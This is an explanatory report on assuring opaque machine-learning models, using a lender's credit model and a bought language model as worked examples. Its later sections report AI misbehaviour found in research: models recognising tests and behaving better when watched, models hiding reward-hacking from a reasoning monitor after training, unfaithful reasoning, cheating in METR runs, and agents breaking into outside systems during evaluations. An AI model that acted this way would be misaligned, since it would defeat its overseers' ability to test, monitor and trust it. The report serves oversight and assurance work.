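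An alarm during operation is useful only if there is something safe to do next. The lender could fall back on its simple model, which gets 3% of decisions wrong instead of 2%. With about 400 applications each working day, that means 12 errors instead of eight, and costs about £20,000 more. Loan officers could instead review all 400 applications, but at ten minutes each this would occupy about eight people for the whole day. The lender therefore has to know the fallback's accuracy and capacity beforehand, and keep it tested and ready. It must also know which inputs the two models share, since a corrupted feed from the credit agency would cause errors in both.

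A circuit breaker halts the model in extreme situations. Its designers need to know how much the triggering measure normally varies, how quickly harm could build up and who may restart the model. The lender typically approves about 240 of its 400 daily applications, and chance alone would rarely move this number by more than 30. The lender could set the breaker to halt the model when daily approvals fall below 200 or rise above 280, after checking that past advertising campaigns and holidays did not cause bigger swings. A needless day-long halt costs only about £20,000, so the lender can afford a few if the breaker might stop a fault that would cost millions.

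This breaker would trip quickly if the model started reading yearly incomes as monthly ones, but not if a fault affected only newly self-employed applicants. About four of them apply each day, so the total would barely change even if the model approved every one.

### What developers of safety-critical systems find difficult

Heyn and colleagues also asked their ten interviewees about specifying runtime monitors, and sorted the difficulties into five groups, one of which was lack of explainability. Engineers normally design a monitor by working out how a fault in one component could spread and cause a failure. Four interviewees could not do this because they could see only the model's inputs and outputs. When a system misbehaved, one of them could not tell whether it had misclassified an object, planned badly or carried out a good plan wrongly.

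Monitoring can only partly make up for not understanding a model, because engineers who don't know how it fails also don't know what to watch for. Part of the problem was commercial. One interviewee said that a supplier did not want to reveal all the details.

Five interviewees also struggled to define which measures and limits should trigger an alarm. Many models output a confidence score, but the interviewees did not know what score would ensure a correct classification. The lender could investigate this by grouping old decisions by confidence score and checking how often the model was right in each group. If it was right in only 85% of the cases with a score of 99%, a monitor that relies on the score will miss too many errors.

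Monitors also use computing power, which is scarce in a car, and can slow a system that has to react in time. One interviewee said that a second check reduced the share of real objects the system detected, because the check sometimes rejected correct detections. A team has to decide how many correct detections it is willing to lose for the safety that such a check adds.

The remaining groups of problems were a lack of guidelines for selecting data and safety standards that do not suit machine learning. A monitor can collect unusual cases for retraining, but a team that has never specified how varied its data should be cannot tell which cases it needs. Because the standards are unsuitable, companies often base the safety of the whole system on a conventional monitor. One interviewee objected that safety should come from the model and the monitor together.

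Heyn and colleagues recommend that suppliers be less secretive, that developers compare confidence measures with actual performance, and that both the model and the monitor have safety requirements. They based these recommendations on what interviewees described, but did not test them in the study.

### How many hospitals monitor their models

Hospitals provide the best recent figures on how common monitoring is. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey of US hospitals. In 2024, 71% used predictive AI built into their electronic records. These hospitals reported the following checks:

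| Check | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

A hospital that monitors one model out of ten counts in the first column but not in the second. The 2026 review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* states that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their models after launch, but that figure appears to be the share that monitored all or most of them.

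*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey but also counted hospitals whose models were not built into their electronic health records. It found that 53.3% of hospitals monitored most or all of their models after launch. All three checks were carried out on most or all models by 46.7% of hospitals, while 32.6% carried out none of them that widely.

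These figures probably make hospitals' monitoring look better than it is. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and nobody checked their answers. The survey did not measure how often a hospital monitored a model or whether it acted on the results. In 18% of the hospitals, the person who answered did not know whether anyone evaluated the models after launch, although the survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's IT.

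The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share that checked for bias rose from 44% to 57%. But poorer hospitals may be falling behind. Healthcare Dive reported on a study of the 2023 data, which found that hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to test models on their own patients' data. A small independent hospital may have nobody who can do this work, and may see too few cases of a disease to detect a decline in a model's performance.

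Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 61% of hospitals had generative AI built into their electronic records in 2025, up from 31.5% in the previous year's survey. The study does not show whether monitoring has kept up with adoption.

A hospital that monitors a model may still find the results hard to interpret. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model with an AUC of about 0.70 over the 19 weeks after launch. The figure ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across quarters of that period. If the hospital had set an alarm at 0.68, it would have had to decide whether the low quarter reflected a decline or normal fluctuation.

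*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide written by clinicians, gives a more pessimistic account than the survey. It states that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI tools they use, and that monitoring is rarely funded and even more rarely compulsory. Both accounts could be true if many hospitals check a model once after launch and not again. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certificate for responsible AI use in June 2026. The certificate's standards include monitoring and validating safety performance, but hospitals can choose whether to apply.

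Local monitoring of AI medical devices has to make up for limited evidence before launch. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites an analysis that found that the evidence for most AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration came from past records at a single site. Recalls and incident reports cannot replace monitoring, because they depend on someone noticing a harm and connecting it with the software. A nurse who sees one patient develop sepsis without an alert has little reason to suspect the model. The hospital can find out how many cases the model missed by comparing all its alerts with all its sepsis cases.

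## Large language models, built or bought

Large language models learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and their developers then train them to follow instructions. The same model can summarise a contract, write software or reply to a complaint. A hospital can count the cases its sepsis model missed by checking which patients developed sepsis, but a lender that uses a language model to answer customers' letters has no such record to compare the answers with. Training a large language model is so expensive that most organisations buy access from a supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the model on its own computers.

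Suppose the lender buys access to such a model and has it draft replies to 50,000 letters a year.

### What changes with a language model

The lender can check its credit model's risk scores against whether borrowers later repay or default. But when a customer asks to pause payments, a language model could give many different good or bad replies, so staff have to write down what makes a reply acceptable before they can test the model. For example, a reply might have to give the right balance, promise nothing the lender will not do, and mention free debt advice to anyone in difficulty.

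People apply the same grading criteria differently. If two members of staff grade 200 drafts and each passes 90% of them, they will agree on about 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement on 170 drafts, or 85%, would therefore be weak evidence that they use the same standard.

The model can also answer the same letter differently each time. If one in 50 of its replies to a particular question is wrong, a tester who asks once has a 98% chance of missing the fault. The tester has to ask about 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

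Suppliers usually disclose little about their training data, so the lender cannot search it for gaps, let alone for poisoned or trait-carrying examples, which are hard to find even with full access. The EU AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a buyer cannot use a summary to check individual examples. Published test scores are also less informative when the training data is secret, because the buyer cannot check whether the test questions were in it. If they were, the model may have memorised the answers.

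The supplier can change the model while the lender is using it. The AI Consortium, a forum co-chaired by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), discussed this problem in February 2026. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), firms may have little control over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice, and may not see how a model's design or performance has changed. If many firms use the same model, one bad update could affect them all at once.

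Some systems also act without waiting for a person. An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, such as looking up an account, changing a payment date and emailing the customer. Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it completes a 20-step task without error only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). An agent may also change a payment date wrongly before anyone checks, whereas a bad draft does no harm until someone sends it.

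### What a buyer can still check

The lender loses some of the checks it could run on a credit model it built itself, and has to adapt others:

| Check | Credit model built in-house | Bought language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the training data | Staff can read every record | The supplier discloses little |
| Testing on the lender's own cases | Staff compare predictions with outcomes | Staff have to grade the answers |
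| Controlling changes | The lender decides when to retrain | The supplier decides, unless the contract limits it |
| Monitoring | Defaults, overrides and drift | Complaints, staff corrections and sampled replies |
| Limiting the use | Possible | Possible |

The lender can test the model on old letters that the supplier has probably never seen. Testing sends these letters to the supplier, so the contract has to stop the supplier from training on them. Customers can help with the grading. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) describes a firm that used AI to improve its replies to complaints. The firm first tried the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer.

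The lender should keep the test letters and rerun them after every update. Suppose the model gave acceptable replies to 460 of 500 letters before an update and 462 afterwards. The new version could have fixed 17 replies and spoiled 15 others. If ten of those 15 letters came from customers who could not afford their payments, the update has made the model worse where mistakes do most harm. The lender should also rerun the test when it changes its standing instructions to the model, since these affect the replies.

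Ordinary software can compare every sum and date in a draft with the customer's account, and block the draft if any don't match. It would not detect a correct balance in a misleading sentence, or an invented right to skip three payments, so staff still have to read a sample of the drafts.

The lender can also restrict what the model does, for example by sending letters about bereavement or legal action straight to staff, and by letting an agent read accounts but not change them. Alternatively, it could require a person to approve each change, though automation bias makes this safeguard weaker than it looks.

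Contracts can make up for some of the missing information. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, lists terms that financial firms increasingly negotiate, including audit rights, information about training data and the model's limitations, and rules for incidents and updates. For the lender, the most useful term might be 60 days' notice of any update, with the old version available in the meantime. The lender could then test the update on the 500 letters and refuse it if the results were poor. A right to compensation is less useful, because it would not help the lender find out whether the model works.

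The supplier may also withdraw the model. One firm in the FCA's examples had to redesign its product when the supplier retired the underlying model. Another had designed its service to work with more than one supplier. The lender could do this too by testing a second model on the same letters every few months, so that it knows how much quality it would lose by switching.

### The UK surveys of 2024 and 2026

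UK financial firms now buy many of their most important AI systems. The best figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey that the Bank has conducted with the FCA. The table compares it with the third, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024):

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 |
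| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all reported AI | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality AI | About 33% | 53% |

The 33% for high-materiality AI in 2024 is an estimate. Firms rated 16% of all their AI uses as highly material, and also 16% of the uses they had bought, so suppliers must have provided the same share of highly material uses as of all uses, about a third.

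Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the Bank and the FCA changed both the mix of firms and the scope of the questions. Most of the detailed findings for 2026 come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Whittaker's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) points out that taking part was voluntary, so firms with an interest in AI may have been more likely to answer. The ten largest users reported 62% of all high-materiality systems, so the 53% in the table mostly reflects what a few big firms do. The rise is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

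Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up 56% of the systems that firms reported in 2026. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, accounted for 17% of reported uses. These categories overlap but are not identical.

In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. The 2026 survey distinguished between systems that firms had built and systems they had bought. According to Lewis Silkin, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, but only 24% for systems from suppliers. For highly material systems from suppliers, Legal 500 reports that 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract.

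The two sets of figures measure different things, so they cannot show whether understanding has improved. Both suggest that firms understand the systems they buy much less well than those they build. Even the 77% may be too high, since the firms assessed themselves. A team that chose the data and the training method might reasonably claim deep technical understanding, yet be unable to say why its model refused a particular applicant.

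Explanation tools will probably help less as firms adopt more generative AI. In 2024, 81% of firms using AI used at least one explanation method, most often feature importance (72%) or SHAP (64%). The most common type of model was gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees and is usually used on data in tables. A table of loan applications might have 20 columns, so SHAP gives 20 scores per applicant. If a customer writes a 1,000-word letter and a language model replies in 200 words, there are 200,000 pairs of input and output words, and scoring every pair would not tell the lender whether the reply was right.

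By 2026, 80% of the firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, and another 14% planned to do so within a year. Most of the deployed agents recommended actions that people then decided on and carried out. Only 2% of firms, or about two of the 105, reported agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% used agents, or planned to use them, to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or start payments.

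Of the firms, 94% had company-wide AI policies. But they were more likely to review a system before launch than to monitor it afterwards, which is a poor match for products that suppliers keep updating.

IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. At 92% of the banks, at least one large language model had been developed or was running outside formal governance, and 42% had no defined way to switch off a model that crossed preset limits. 63% said they would be willing to use a black-box model that performed better than an explainable one. The question assumed better performance, which a bank would first have to establish. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI products to banks, took part in the research, and SAS has an interest in showing that banks need better governance.

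### What supervisors now expect

Some firms would like supervisors to ask less about how models work inside. The Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records several participants saying that the traditional emphasis on a model's inner workings "wasn't tenable or fully effective" for increasingly complex AI. They suggested putting more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails, which limit what a system may do or produce. They also doubted that banks could keep validating models as they do now once generative AI and agents became common.

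These views came from firms, unnamed in the summary, that have to pay for validation. They still had a practical point, because a bank cannot study the inner workings of a model it can access only through a supplier. But their preferred methods have weaknesses too. One member of the AI Consortium thought that, as systems become more complex, errors might become hard to detect from outputs alone, and firms might have to monitor a system's individual components in real time. A buyer could monitor only the components it can see.

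The FCA has moved some way towards judging firms by results. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, collects examples of good and poor practice from its work with firms. The document contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA accepts that a firm may not always be able to explain a complex system in technical detail. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA wants consumers to know when a firm uses AI, what the AI does, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. The FCA criticises firms that explain how a model works but do not show that customers get good outcomes.

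A letter saying "our neural network weighed your data" would be of little use to a refused applicant, so the lender would do better to say that AI produced the decision, give a reason it has checked, and explain how to ask for a review.

The FCA also found firms that had accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them. The 81% of firms that relied on assurances and contracts for their most important bought systems may also have run their own tests, so the figure does not show how common this mistake is. Testing a supplier's claims can be difficult. *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (MLex, 2026) reports that the FCA, after dealing with about 140 firms in 2025, called it a "challenge" to judge whether suppliers' use of AI fits a firm's approach to risk.

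The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) mentions one firm whose independent ethics panel reviewed proposed uses before launch, and another that kept an up-to-date list of signs that a chatbot user might be vulnerable and need a human adviser. Some firms had added governance only after launch, or had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed. The FCA warned that human review can give false comfort while a fault in the model goes uncorrected. It also encourages firms to keep an inventory of their AI agents so that none goes unmonitored.

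The US model risk guidance of April 2026, SR 26-2, does not cover generative or agentic AI. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies call these technologies "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. A bank could therefore apply the guidance to a neural network that scores loans, but would have no equivalent for a language model that writes to borrowers.

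One of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), partly filled this gap in November 2026 with a framework for its bank examiners. The framework, which calls generative and agentic AI "super intelligence", covers uses such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, and has sections on testing, suppliers, performance monitoring and independent challenge (OCC, 2026). The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) says examiners may check whether a bank keeps enough records to reconstruct an agent's important actions, and whether it can suspend the agent and reverse the harm. The framework sets no new requirements, so banks have a better idea of what examiners will ask but still don't know how much testing is enough.

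### What developers rely on

Developers of language models also depend largely on tests. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as finding security flaws in software. Behaviour tests measure how it tends to act, for example whether it refuses dangerous requests or stays within its permissions. After release, developers monitor how people use the model and can block requests or close accounts.

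Developers publish many of their test results in a system card, a document released with a new model. The lender can use it to learn about known weaknesses and decide what to test. But the company selling the model chose the tests and wrote the card, and none of the tests used the lender's letters.

Outside organisations also test some models, and their results can be hard to interpret. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated, meaning it got a good score without doing the task as intended. Counting those runs as failures gives a lower estimate than counting them as successes.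 METR did not consider the results robust.

The lender could run into the same problem with an agent that handles complaints. If staff judge the agent by how many complaints it closes, it can score well by closing them without solving anything. Staff would learn more from reading 100 of the closed complaints than from the total.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is also misleading if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as increasingly common. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and always stays within its permissions in those. Testers would measure a rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true one. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong figure.

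Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by using real tasks instead of invented ones. The lender can do this by sending its 500 old letters through the same system as the day's post, with nothing to mark them as a test. It should also compare the test results with what staff find when they check live replies. If the model makes twice as many mistakes in live replies, either the old letters are out of date or the model behaves differently when tested.

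Tests of agents can cause harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security evaluations. A lender's agent would have a much narrower task, but these incidents are a good reason to enforce an agent's limits through its access rights instead of relying on instructions. Legal 500 reports that the FCA has confirmed its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. For the lender, a reportable near-miss could be an agent that tried to change thousands of accounts and was blocked.

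### Reading the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have a second model read it for signs of misconduct. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), using a model that had learned to pass programming tests without solving the problems. A weaker model acting as monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, but 60% when it saw only the actions.

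The researchers then trained the first model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag. It continued to cheat but learned to keep signs of its cheating out of its reasoning. Developers can therefore make the monitor useless if they respond to bad reasoning in the obvious way, by training the model not to write it.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the rates may differ in newer ones.

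Newer models are not necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI has stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, is less monitorable. Developers therefore need to measure how much misconduct a monitor catches each time they build a new model.

A member of the AI Consortium suggested that following a language model's reasoning could help firms assess how decisions have evolved during development. The lender could check the reasoning for clues to errors. For example, if the reasoning behind a draft mentions the wrong interest rate, staff know what to correct. They still have to check the draft when the reasoning looks sensible, and some suppliers show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

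### Partial evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for warning signs in a model's internal signals. Barez and colleagues describe a classifier that detected a hidden trigger this way, but researchers had planted the trigger, so they had labelled examples to train the classifier on. Developers have no such examples for a fault that nobody has found.

Another approach is to look for patterns in the model's internal signals that correspond to a recognisable idea, then strengthen or suppress them and see how the output changes. Anthropic did this before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Its system card reports that when researchers suppressed patterns associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that some of its good behaviour had depended on recognising that it was being tested, which is difficult to establish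 from outputs alone.

Such findings can support a developer's other tests but cannot replace them. The patterns account for only part of what a model computes, and researchers have to infer what each one means.

The lender cannot use these methods itself unless the supplier gives auditors or customers access to the internal signals. The lender can still ask whether the supplier checked for test recognition before the latest update, and what happened when researchers suppressed it. If the supplier has no answer, the lender should give less weight to the behaviour tests in the system card and more to the model's replies that its own staff have read.

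## Combining the checks into a case for use

After checking the credit model, the lender has a risk rating, a data review, test results, SHAP charts, experts' comments and a monitoring plan. Someone still has to decide whether this evidence justifies using the model. An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case, and the nuclear and rail industries have written safety cases for decades.

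*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is test results, records and other things people can check. The argument, which writers easily leave out, is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, 3,000 tests without a failure are evidence that the lender's model rarely fails only if there is reason to think the tests resemble real applications.

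### A short case for the lending model

The lender's main claim could be that the model is acceptable for approving or refusing unsecured personal loans of up to £25,000, provided that loan officers decide the applications of the newly self-employed. Using the scores for credit cards would need a new case. The main claim depends on four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
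| The loan records suit the purpose | Review of sources, labels and missing groups | Future applicants will resemble past ones |
| The model is accurate enough | Error rates on later loans, by group, and comparison with the simple model | The model is not much worse on applicants the lender would normally refuse |
| The model's reasons will still hold in use | The £40 test, stress tests, SHAP charts and the experts' review | Staff looked for faults in the right places |
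| The lender can limit the damage from a failure | Trials of the circuit breaker and the fallback model | A serious fault will affect something that staff monitor |

Because staff cannot interpret the model, the case has a gap at the sub-claim about the model's reasons. If the model were readable, a reviewer could check whether each of its rules would still hold after a rise in interest rates. With an opaque model, staff can only say that they looked for bad reasons and found none. To conclude that the model has no bad reasons that matter, they have to assume that they looked in the right places. A hospital that had never seen the asthma rule could have made the same assumption in good faith.

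The lender can narrow the sub-claim, for example by saying that staff tested for 12 named shortcuts and the model uses none of them. The main claim then depends more on limiting the damage from shortcuts that nobody named. A fault that affects a small group would not trip the circuit breaker, so the lender also needs a safeguard that works whatever the fault is, such as a lower limit on each loan.

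Small doubts also add up. If the main claim depends on four sub-claims and an assessor is 95% sure of each, the doubts could total 20%, leaving the assessor only 80% sure of the main claim. If the assessor is only 80% sure of the sub-claim about the model's reasons, confidence in the main claim could be as low as 65%. Someone who approves the sub-claims one at a time may not notice the total doubt.

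### AMLAS and the interpretability pattern

Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method for building such cases in 2021. It is called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, and has six stages. At each stage, developers fill in a ready-made piece of argument with their own evidence:

1. They define what the model does in the larger system and which safety requirements apply to it.
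2. They turn these into requirements that they can test. The lender might require that a £40 change in income never moves the risk score by more than one point.
3. They specify what data the model needs, collect it and justify any shortfall.
4. They train the model and record why they chose its type and settings.
5. They verify the model on data that its developers have not seen, because developers who know the test cases may tune the model to pass them.
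6. They install the model and test the whole system, including what happens when the model or its inputs fail.

If the evidence at one stage is too weak, the developers go back to an earlier one. The method was designed with systems such as self-driving cars in mind, where a person can usually tell from a picture whether the model recognised the pedestrian. The lender has no such check for applicants it refused, so its evidence would be weakest at the verification stage.

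Rhys Ward and Ibrahim Habli, also at York, published a pattern in 2020 for arguing that a model is interpretable enough. The developers have to show that they chose the right method and format for the explanation, and that the right people get it at the right time and in the right setting. For example, a validator at the lender might need a week before launch to study charts of the model's general behaviour, while a refused applicant needs one accurate sentence with the decision.

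In his guidance, Ward distinguishes understanding a harmful decision afterwards from understanding a system well enough to prevent one. The lender can learn much about a past decision by rerunning the logged application with different inputs until the decision changes. It cannot reliably understand the model well enough to prevent harmful decisions, because that requires knowing how the model will treat applicants unlike any that staff have tried. Ward also asks developers to check that explanations are faithful to what the system does, which is difficult when the explanations are post-hoc and the model is opaque. Developers who follow the pattern honestly may therefore conclude that their model is not interpretable enough, and would have to change it or restrict its use.

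### Cases for systems that keep changing

Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases do not work well for modern AI. An aircraft engineer can divide the claim that a control system is safe into claims about its components, because someone designed each component to a specification. Developers of a large neural network discover many of its abilities only after training. They often have no correct answers to test against, so they argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, which may never have been certified. A supplier that runs the model can also change it after the buyer has finished the safety case.

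The paper sorts the parts of a safety case into types, including five types of argument and seven families of evidence. The lender could use this list to see what its case lacks. The lender has no mechanistic evidence, which comes from a model's inner workings, so it cannot base a causal argument on such evidence. It can still argue by comparison that the opaque model makes fewer errors than the simple one, without knowing why.

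Lee and colleagues also provide patterns for four recurring problems:

- finding out through testing what a system can do;
- judging it without known correct answers;
- keeping the case valid when the system changes;
- deciding whether a risk is below an agreed threshold.

They illustrate their approach with a government system that evaluates tenders. They want developers to link claims to live measurements, and propose software that would update the case as new results arrive. A regulator or an accredited body would check the case, and a shared registry would keep the approved versions. For the lender, such software could replace last month's error rate with this month's, but staff would have to judge whether the rest of the argument still held.

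### How aviation treats the gap

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans openly for models that nobody can fully explain. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, it asks developers to show, through planned and systematic work, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new data and in difficult conditions. EASA calls this learning assurance. Developers also have to provide explainability, which EASA defines broadly as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results. Engineers and accident investigators need detail about the model's inner workings, while pilots need information they can use during a flight.

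EASA accepts that developers may not be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet all these objectives. If they cannot, they have to judge whether the remaining risk needs another layer of protection, which EASA calls safety risk mitigation. They consider how much of the learning assurance and explainability work they completed, how the system has performed in service, how much authority it has and how critical its function is. The usual protection is a monitor that checks the model's output and, if something is wrong, disconnects the AI system and hands over to a conventional backup. Where necessary, the backup has to be independent of the model.

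This extra layer can make up only for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, not for a missing safety assessment or poor information security. The lender could adopt the same rule. A circuit breaker would then help make up for the gap in its case, but the lender would still have to study how the model could harm applicants.

EASA also limits where developers may use such models. Aviation assigns airborne software and hardware a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA says it will at first accept models trained on labelled examples only at level C or below, and models trained on unlabelled data only at level D. Better explanations alone would not justify lifting these limits, because explainability is just one of seven main challenges that Delseny and colleagues identify in certifying machine learning. Another is specifying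 what the system should do.

The concept paper is not binding. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications, also meant to meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds systems that operate with a remote human or none at all. Comments on it closed in August.

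The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls black-box systems unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance if nobody can understand or track how they reach their decisions. EASA told Halldale that it would at first limit how critical AI systems can be and would not let safety-related ones keep learning in operation. For now, both would keep opaque models out of the most critical functions, so they disagree mainly about less critical ones.

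In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This approach would suit a tool whose results an engineer can recalculate, but it would work poorly for the lender's credit model because a loan officer cannot verify that an applicant will repay.

### Why several checks may add less than they seem to

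Suppose the lender uses three checks that each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of faults, or one in 1,000.

Now suppose that 5% of faults are invisible to all three checks because they rely on the same loan records. Each check can still miss 10% of faults on its own. Five percentage points are the invisible faults, and the other five come from the remaining 95%, where each check misses 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. If the misses among these visible faults are unrelated, the share of faults that all three checks miss is

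0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501.

About 50 faults in 1,000 now get through instead of one, although measuring each check separately would not show the difference. A fourth check on the same loan records would hardly help, but even a poor check that misses half of all faults would reduce the 50 to about 25 if its misses were unrelated to those records.

The lender's data review, accuracy tests and SHAP charts all use the same records, which lack outcomes for refused applicants. If the model wrongly refuses a certain kind of applicant, all three checks could miss it.

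Staff can look for such overlap by planting faults. They could train 100 copies of the model, each with a different known fault, and record which checks detect each fault. If two checks each miss ten faults and their misses are unrelated, they should share about one miss. With the blind spot in the example, they would share about five. But staff can plant only faults they have thought of, so this test will probably underestimate the overlap.

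### Making the checks less dependent

Separate data helps most when the existing data causes the blind spot, as with the random sample of applicants whom the lender would normally refuse. If the lender approved 200 of them and a quarter defaulted at a cost of £5,000 each, the sample would cost £250,000, less any interest from the others. That is expensive for one check, but small compared with the £5 million a year that the opaque model is supposed to save. A second sample of ordinary borrowers would cost less, but it would not show how the applicants whom the lender normally refuses would repay.

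Separate teams help because people tend to overlook their own mistakes. The lender could have a team that didn't develop the model choose the final test cases and keep them secret. But separate teams can make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which people at two universities independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated.

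Combining methods helps if they can fail for different reasons. A second neural network trained on the same loans could learn the same shortcut as the first. A fixed rule that refers every loan with repayments above 40% of income would not learn the shortcut, but it would still fail if the income figure were wrong. Checking a sample of incomes against payslips would test for that error.

Aviation rules sometimes let engineers hold a component to a lower standard if independent components back it up. EASA doesn't currently allow this reduction for items within the machine-learning part of a system. The lender could likewise give no credit for an extra check until someone has explained which faults it would catch that the others miss.

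### Evidence that supports the claim without testing it

In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in his official review (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. The people who prepared the safety case had generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

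Leveson, who studies accidents, argued in 2011 that people whose task is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. An opaque model makes this easier, because a team can run thousands of tests that the model passes without trying the one it would fail. The lender's case could contain 200 pages of accurate results and still omit the broker whose forms round incomes.

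One reply is effective challenge, in which independent reviewers try to prove the claim false. The Nimrod case shows that independence on paper is not enough. The Ministry of Defence had hired a second company as independent adviser, but according to the review, that company approved the work without reading the reports. The lender should therefore give its reviewers time to run their own tests, and judge the reviewers by the faults they find rather than by whether they finish on schedule.

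Another reply is to write down defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, 2020) includes this step in its approach. For the lender, one defeater would be that the model penalises round incomes, which staff can test by adding £40 to them. Another would be that all the test loans date from years of low interest rates. If staff can't rule that out, the doubt should stay in the case, where the manager who accepts the risk will see it. The list still includes only doubts that somebody thought of, and there is little experimental evidence on how much such lists improve decisions.

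Organisations can also revise the case after incidents. Suppose loan officers discover that the model has been refusing people who are paid weekly because it treats their weekly pay as monthly income. Correcting the input would fix those decisions, but the lender should also find out which sub-claims were wrong and why every check missed the fault. If the data review, the tests and the experts all used a table where someone had already converted weekly pay to monthly figures, the lender needs at least one check that starts from the application forms.
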